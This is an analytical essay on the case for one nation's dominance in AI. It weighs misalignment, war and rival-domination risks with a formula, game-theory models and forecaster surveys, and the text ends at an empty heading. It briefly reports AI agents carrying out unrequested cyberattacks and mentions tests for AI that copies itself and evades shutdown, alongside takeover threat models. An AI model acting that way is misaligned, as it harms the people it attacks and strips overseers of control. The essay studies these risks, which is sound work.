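# Self-serving and uncertain risk estimates in arguments for AI hegemony

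## The case for one nation's dominance in AI

Advocates of AI hegemony argue that one nation, nearly always the United States, should dominate the most advanced artificial intelligence because the alternatives are more likely to end in catastrophe. They fear that a close race would push developers to neglect safety, that evenly matched powers might fight, and that an authoritarian government might pull ahead and use AI to subdue everyone else. Most accept that dominance is dangerous too. Their argument therefore depends on how likely each danger is, and informed people disagree widely about those probabilities. Many who describe these dangers also run AI companies, invest in them, or serve the governments that would hold the power.

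AI hegemony, or dominance, is one nation's lasting superiority in AI, large enough to let it set the terms for all others. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower every rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition: advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A nation can have such an advantage without using it. Parity, in which no nation has such an advantage, can result from a treaty or from two rivals keeping pace with each other. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, at worst beyond human control. Non-domination, an idea from political philosophy, is freedom from anyone's unchecked power. A small country lacks it if a neighbour could crush it at will, even if that neighbour is benevolent and never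 does.

### The argument in its advocates' terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the argument at length in June 2024. He had belonged to the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had fired him that April. He later founded an AI investment fund, which a course guide from Aalborg University puts at over $1.5 billion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and complete decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and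 Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and would probably let its holder destroy even an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire. The Gulf War doesn't support the claim about nuclear forces, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. For that claim he relies on conjecture about future sensors, missile defences and swarms of tiny drones.

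The lead also gives a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress from human level to far beyond it takes months. Keeping control might then require delaying six months at a critical moment, or moving much of the available computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do either, which would be impossible with a lead of two months.

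Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would not hold, though it would provide the same time if it did. Because a lead of a few months could settle the balance of power permanently, every signatory would have a strong motive to cheat and good reason to suspect the others. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were different, he argues, because they left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He proposes instead a settlement once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons.

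He therefore relies on all three dangers: loss of control in a tight race, a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, and war with weapons that do not yet exist. He gives no probability for any of them. He sees a "real chance" that the last stretch of the race coincides with a world war, and calls the odds of a good enough treaty slim. He also writes that he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), although the danger from a rival depends on what it would do with an advantage as well as on whether it gets one.

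Four months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build larger systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as leverage and offer a share of AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that backed its promotion of democracy, until even the most hostile states did better by giving up the competition. Amodei allowed that the advantage might be temporary at first, but hoped that democracies could turn it into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. He warns that AI could strengthen authoritarian power through conquest abroad and repression at home. He calls this danger "too terrible to contemplate" but does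 not estimate how likely it is, and he presents the strategy itself as his current guess. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, reported in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other people in national-security and technology circles privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

The Trump administration made the goal official in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan that has "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, in a sentence that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote and that comes with no probability and no named catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct four assumptions behind such calls:

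- Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is racing already, or probably will.

They also separate an appeal to national self-interest from a moral claim that one side's victory would be much better for the world. People in Washington can easily miss the difference, but American self-interest alone gives a Brazilian no reason to want the United States to win. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both make the moral claim, which holds only if democracies would use the advantage well.

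Anthropic published its own version in May 2026. *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* describes two possible states of the world two years on. In the favourable one, the United States has tightened its export controls on AI chips and has curbed "distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a competitor's. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, Chinese institutions have adopted AI faster, and cheap Chinese systems have spread across much of the world. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, rests its preference on three risk claims:

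- AI could free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers.
- AI will shape the military balance, since a government could put a new capability in cyberattack or autonomous targeting into the field within weeks.
- A neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without adequate safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

The paper gives many numbers, but no probability of tyranny, war or loss of control. The numbers measure things other than risk. For example, Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. The paper's only firm statement of likelihood is about an opportunity. It sees a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as the year American AI could have broken away.

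Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, notes that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. But on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for a slowdown that would restrain his own company along with its competitors. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned but more capable could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with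 authoritarian states.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, reports that Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the CCP allows. He argues that if Chinese developers pull ahead, they may run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they escape those risks, they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies". He calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" but gives no probability for either outcome.

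The condition does make the length of the lead important. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, put the lead at six to nine months in a discussion that Stanford University published as *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Without distillation, he said, it might be nearer 18 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six to nine months would not be enough for that, but 18 might be, which helps to explain why a plan for slowing down also includes asking Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. This plan and Aschenbrenner's version share a difficulty, because a country that uses its whole lead for safety work ends up level with its rival. An advocate therefore has to decide how much of the lead to use, and that depends on whether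 misalignment or the rival is the more probable danger.

### A lead, a decisive advantage and rule

Participants in this debate often run together three different aims: staying ahead of other countries, being able to overpower them, and governing them.

Anthropic asks for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It objects to the word "race" because a race ends with one side winning for good, and it expects the contest to continue. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it thinks would go best from a position of strength. It would be wrong to present this as a bid for world rule. But Anthropic's favourable scenario goes further than the lead it asks for. In that scenario, the American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who extend the lead and so attract others, and an "overwhelming" advantage deters aggression. Several years of that would produce hegemony,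 whether or not anyone intended it.

Advocates differ on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months is shorter than the gap in Amodei's comparison but meets Aschenbrenner's standard, so whether that lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* concludes that neither country is likely to hold a decisive advantage for long, since Chinese developers trail by only months. Bauschard doubts that a lead should be measured in months, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest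 mathematics while the other has AI at work in more factories and vehicles. Anthropic partly agrees, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

The more modest aim also makes losing the race less alarming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that defeat would be much less terrible if AI confers no decisive advantage, because the other nations could jointly resist the winner and might eventually catch up. Anyone who thinks an American lead would not be permanent has to say the same of a Chinese one. Anthropic can reply that even a temporary Chinese lead would strengthen repression, in China and in the states that buy its technology, and would expose American infrastructure to better hackers. Those harms are serious but smaller than permanent subjection, so an argument based on a lead of some months should not be made as if world conquest were at stake.

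None of these writers asks to rule other countries. Aschenbrenner would promise rivals noninterference, and the members of Amodei's proposed coalition would each keep full authority over their own affairs. J. Michael Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy in Washington, demands permanent superiority most openly. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* he writes that the United States can allow "no peer competitor" and must always dominate in AI. Beijing draws few such distinctions. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony". That overstates the essay's call to slow down. The term better describes the entente strategy of 2024, since a coalition that sets the terms for AI and induces its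 adversaries to stop competing has hegemony, even if it governs nobody outside its borders.

A promise not to rule does not secure non-domination either. If one state could overpower all the others, nobody could hold it to a guarantee of noninterference, and the other states would depend on its continued goodwill. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the temptation to crush opposition. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition will restrain its use.

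### Three probabilities

Amodei declines to put a number on the risk of catastrophe because it depends on how people build and govern AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the same essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He is right that the risk is not fixed, but a case for one policy over another still needs an estimate of the risk under each.

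The case for dominance depends mostly on how much three probabilities would differ if the United States pursued dominance rather than accepting parity. These are the probabilities that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, that the strongest states go to war with one another, and that a rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it.

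## The calculation the case depends on

The three dangers fit on one scale if human extinction counts as a loss of 1 and every other disaster as a fraction of that. A policy's expected loss is the size of each disaster multiplied by its probability, all added up, and the better policy is the one with the smaller sum. Comparing the sums for dominance and for parity gives a short test. Seeking dominance is better if

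s·Δw + q·Δr > Δm + d

where

- Δw is the amount by which seeking dominance cuts the probability of great-power war, and s is how bad such a war would be;
- Δr is the amount by which it cuts the probability of rival domination, and q is how bad that would be;
- Δm is the amount by which it raises the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, which the formula counts as extinction;
- d is the expected cost of dominance itself, meaning the harm that the dominant state might do to other countries or to its own people.

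Any of the differences can be negative. The test compares policies that a government could adopt now, so Δw must include any war that the attempt at dominance might provoke, and Δr must allow for the chance that the United States tries for dominance and China gets it. The test also assumes that expected value is the right basis for choosing, which some philosophers deny for cases where nobody knows the probabilities well.

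### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, with the harm of extinction set at 1. Suppose that a great-power war would be a tenth as bad as extinction, and that seeking dominance would reduce the chance of such a war by 10 percentage points without affecting the chance of rival domination. The benefit is 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.010. If seeking dominance adds half a percentage point of misalignment risk (0.005) and dominance itself does 0.002 of harm, the total harm is 0.007 and dominance is better. Each later row of the table keeps the earlier changes and adds one more.

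| Assumptions | Benefits (s·Δw + q·Δr) | Costs (Δm + d) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1, Δw = 0.10, Δr = 0, Δm = 0.005, d = 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.007 | Dominance |
| Misalignment risk rises by more: Δm = 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.022 | Parity |
| Dominance also averts rival domination: q = 0.3, Δr = 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.022 | Dominance |
| Seeking dominance makes war likelier: Δw = −0.10 | 0.020 | 0.022 | Parity |

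The answer changes with every row. Increasing Δm by one and a half percentage points would reverse the first result, and informed people's estimates of misalignment risk differ by far more than that. Past wars provide some evidence about the risk of war, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control or a state subdue the world with AI. Someone who knew the exact effect on war would still not know which policy was better, because the term with the least evidence can determine the result.

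The harm from dominance itself is easy to overlook because the example makes it so small. If American dominance instead had a 10% chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as a rival's, then with q at 0.3, d would be 0.03, the costs in the third row would rise to 0.050, and parity would be better. The newsletter Nonzero gave reasons to take this harm seriously in February 2026. It listed American attacks on other countries that it regards as breaches of the UN Charter, from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in January 2026, and contrasted them with China's record, which includes no military assault on a sovereign nation since the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. These records are a reason not to set d at zero, but they are weaker evidence of how either state would behave if no other state could retaliate.

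### Totals and differences

Forecasters usually estimate a total, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or that a world war breaks out by some date. The test depends on the difference in risk between two policies, which a total does not reveal. A forecaster who puts the risk of a misalignment catastrophe at 10% could believe that it is 10% under both dominance and parity, in which case Δm is zero and the risk does not affect the comparison. The same forecaster could also believe that it is 10% under dominance and 8% under parity, which makes Δm 0.02, as in the second row of the table.

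*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of an AI race to examine the case in which catastrophe would strike everyone and is equally likely whether or not a given state waits. Waiting then protects nobody, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, and a rational state races for the prize. In the model's "suicide region", states race even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe enlarges that region because it makes their expected outcome worse without giving either state a reason to stop.

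Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused to make its system safe. They base the 15% on surveys in which researchers estimated the total risk from AI, so they are assuming that a pause would remove all of that risk. They conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they state the assumption openly and a reader can change it.

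*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, centres its model on the difference. It assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each can choose only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. In the model, countries tend to accelerate when they value arriving first more than they fear the added risk. When they fear the risk more, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

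Advocates of dominance can also argue that Δm is negative, because a country with a long lead can pause to do safety work. If a lead cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the harm side of the example would be −0.01 + 0.002 = −0.008. Dominance would then be better even if it had no effect on the risk of war or of domination by a rival.

Whether a lead has this effect depends on how a country gets it and what the country does with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. Much safety research also consists of tests for when developers should stop, which are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk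 of an AI Race*, add that the US government would have to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, whose stated aim is "global AI dominance".

A lead therefore lowers the risk only if it provides more time than was lost in the rush to gain it. A country that gets ahead by slowing its rival down, as Anthropic proposes to do with export controls, loses less time and has a stronger case that Δm is negative. Even so, the rival may respond by cutting corners. Under some conditions in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, and a catastrophe caused by the laggard would harm both.

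### Why the inputs move together

The table changes its inputs separately, but a single belief about AI can move all of them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this the basis of their case against a race to superintelligence. Their title refers to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. They accept, for the sake of argument, two things that an advocate of racing has to believe:

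- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, military power has to jump suddenly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, and the new capabilities have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
- Governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Otherwise they would have no reason to race.

These beliefs make war more likely. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, China would have a reason to stop it in time. A limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, might seem less dangerous than permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this and find that each weakens the case for racing:

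- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing.
- The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous and visible infrastructure, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might expect to win and so have no need to attack, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Chinese espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because it erases the American lead if it works and gives China more reason to attack if it fails.

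The same beliefs also imply a greater risk of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate this risk, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat every army would threaten the state that built it if it escaped. To outclass even rivals whose AI is only slightly worse, the system would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop new methods of control.

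An American victory in the race might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, because whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign states could also overpower domestic opponents. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Racing increases the danger because it calls for speed and secrecy, which keep legislators and the public out of decisions.

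A larger military advantage raises q·Δr, because it makes keeping the prize from China more important, but it also pushes Δw below zero and raises both Δm and d. An advocate who assumes a decisive advantage when estimating the benefits has to assume it when estimating the harms too. Katzke and Futerman put no probabilities on the three dangers, so the argument does not show whether the benefits or the harms grow faster.

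The step about war is weaker than the others, because governments may not be as well informed as the argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and a state seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger of an attack would grow if a rival's systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion, which is also when a lead would be worth most.

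Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own system escapes control and threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it sets q at 1 and builds. The answer may differ for humanity as a whole. If q is 0.3 and the whole 20% is Chinese dominance, the expected harm is 0.06 from holding back and 0.10 from building. Building is better for humanity only if loss of control makes up at least about 6 of the 20 percentage points.

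### Whether the prize is worth the race

Katzke and Futerman grant the decisive advantage, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant it at first and later question it. They begin with the dangers, and list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- People use well-behaved AI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival.
- Repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses.
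- People hand control to AI gradually, because anyone who refuses falls behind.

Solving the alignment problem directly addresses only takeover by misaligned AI. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and public debate, and a race leaves less of both. The formula has no separate terms for collapse or a gradual loss of control. A fuller version would have to add them, and if racing makes these outcomes more likely, they count against racing.

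They also describe how AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence without superintelligence. Better intelligence might reveal where submarines and missiles are, autonomous weapons might threaten command systems, and automated advice might leave leaders only minutes to decide. A government that merely suspects its opponent of having these abilities may put its own weapons on hair-trigger alert.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then ask whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers. That may depend on the size of the gap between them, whereas advocates imagine some level of capability that defeats everything below it. AI at capability level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide gap is hard to keep because rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security stood at about level two or three on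 a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined and well-resourced state from stealing a model. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

They summarise the argument by changing the payoffs in a simple game between two countries. The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference. The advocates' version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing each other.

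| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The final row is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so and prefers to race if it does not. Katzke and Futerman reach the same result. But counting only the dangers does not change what either country should do, since racing alone still has a payoff of 4, against 3 if both hold back. The trust dilemma comes from giving winning a lower value and cooperation a higher one, and both are judgements about the points in dispute. The table may understate Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, because a misaligned system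 could also ruin a country that races alone, and the table does not lower that country's payoff when it counts the dangers.

Together, the two papers imply that racing for AI is very dangerous if AI gives a decisive advantage, and that there is less to win if it does not. An intermediate lead is also possible, one that strengthens the United States in many ways without threatening China's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage need not mean racing to superintelligence. The lead that Anthropic asks for may be of this kind, but Aschenbrenner's plan is not, because it depends on defeating China's deterrent.

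### If the rival will race anyway

The best reply to both papers is that mutual restraint is not an option. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates more often argue that China would race whatever the United States did than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. If they are right, the world faces most of the dangers of a race either way, and American restraint would make a Chinese victory much more likely. In the formula, Δm becomes small and Δr large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, and every version of their table favours racing in that case.

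In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether a state should pause depends heavily on whether its rival does. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper examines. The formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, the catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad for pausing to be the better choice.

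Advocates add that no treaty could provide the necessary confidence. Aschenbrenner's reason was that states would be tempted to cheat. Hunter Ash, a commentator who does not share the worry about misalignment, argues that nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI is the same as using it. He says that if China built AGI in secret and kept control of it, the United States could not retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

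*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher that quotes Ash, disputes that figure. If neither side builds, the payoff is zero. A state that builds alone gains W, the value of winning, if it keeps control, and suffers a catastrophe of size D if it does not. It should hold back when the chance of catastrophe is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if nine times as bad, and 1% if 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

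Above the threshold, mutual restraint is stable only among states that trust each other to keep to it, so Ash's worry still applies. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, the essay's payoffs imply that a state facing a 20% chance of catastrophe should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. With an 11% chance, it has to be about 90% sure. If losing is worse than −1, it needs more confidence in both cases. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect, partly because the huge data centres involved would be easy to see. That follows for someone who thinks the danger is high, but someone who puts it just above the threshold needs inspections that hardly ever fail. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make inspection harder. People may therefore disagree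 about whether treaties can work because they disagree about how likely misalignment is.

A rival's determination to race does not by itself make racing wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the competitors to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing theirs in. The comparison works best against those who think misalignment is likely. An advocate can answer that soldiers in any city would endanger all of them, while treasure would benefit only the city that gets it.

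Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly answer that no rival is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign that China was racing to AGI, and they argued that an American race would give China a reason to start. If so, the policy would help create the danger used to justify it, and Δr could be small or even negative. The advocates' reply depends on how much American restraint would change China's behavior, which cannot be determined from China's present ambitions alone.

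## Estimates of misalignment and of great-power war

Published forecasts of AI catastrophe and great-power war nearly always give the total risk, but the choice between dominance and parity depends on how much the risk differs between them. The totals are still useful as limits on that difference. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.4% chance of wiping out humanity even in an all-out race cannot also think that racing adds more than 0.4 percentage points to that risk.

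### The newest forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The term goes back to a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they picked the most accurate 2% and had them work together, and the team beat even the intelligence analysts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled fairly soon.

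Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents considered two versions of the future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

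| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary includes no medians for superforecasters or the public on this question, but it does for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters, usually the sceptics about AI, gave the highest estimate. But a failure in one power grid could meet that threshold, so they could still think extinction very unlikely.

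The summary does not give the number of participants. An earlier round had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The 2026 medians probably come from groups of roughly that size.

Experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This gives a rough way to estimate Δm, the misalignment risk that seeking dominance would add. If the attempt made the rapid scenario 10 percentage points more likely and the slow one 10 points less likely, it would add about 0.8 points to the risk. An advocate who wants to win by slowing China down with export controls could answer that the attempt would add no risk.

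The calculation has other weaknesses. It attributes the whole difference between two imagined worlds to speed, although optimists and pessimists on the panel did agree that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. The institute asked about AI-related deaths in general, so the figures include deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. They also concern a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction.

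The panel's answers also bear on d, the harm that dominance itself might do. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The United States is one of the eight. Without the assumption of rapid progress, experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. So if a race produces rapid progress, it may also make the winner less fit to be trusted with dominance.

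### The tournament of 2022

The institute had asked about similar dangers four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, participants forecast alone and in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians below. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

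| Disaster by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of people within five years | 4% | not given |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | not given |

Hadshar's text gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so she has probably swapped the two totals. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons, climate and disease as well as AI. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction, and the often-repeated figure of 3% is the median of their answers.

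Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction estimates by the median catastrophe estimates suggests that about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. These ratios are crude, but they affect s, the badness of a great-power war as a fraction of the badness of extinction. On these figures, even for a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction would contribute only about 0.02 to s, and the rest would have to come from the deaths and destruction themselves. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival over the very long run should therefore give war a low s, and will see less benefit in a policy that prevents it.

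Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would answer. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk than the rest. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, close to the superforecasters' figure, but that group had only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at predicting others' answers mainly by predicting those of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

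Some of their low figures came from doubt that highly capable AI would arrive this century. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Doubt about AI's arrival is now a weaker reason for a low estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2047 if that happens.

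### Eight weeks of argument

A gap like the one between 0.38% and 3% might close if the two sides spent long enough considering each other's reasons. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read background papers, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

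By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. Both also expected powerful AI. The median probability that AI would exceed human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed about how quickly the world would change after that. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Their estimates of harm over the next thousand years were similar, with the sceptics giving a 30%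 chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

This limits what an advocate of dominance can take from the sceptics. Aschenbrenner's case depends on an intelligence explosion that turns a lead of months into a decisive advantage. The sceptics think extinction is unlikely this century largely because they don't expect such sudden progress. Anyone who accepts their 0.12% estimate and their reasons for it has to give up most of the advantage expected from a lead, and has several more decades to negotiate.

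The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments. But the institute calculated that one of the best questions would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point. The groups disagreed more deeply about which precedent to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents.

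### Why a good record settles little

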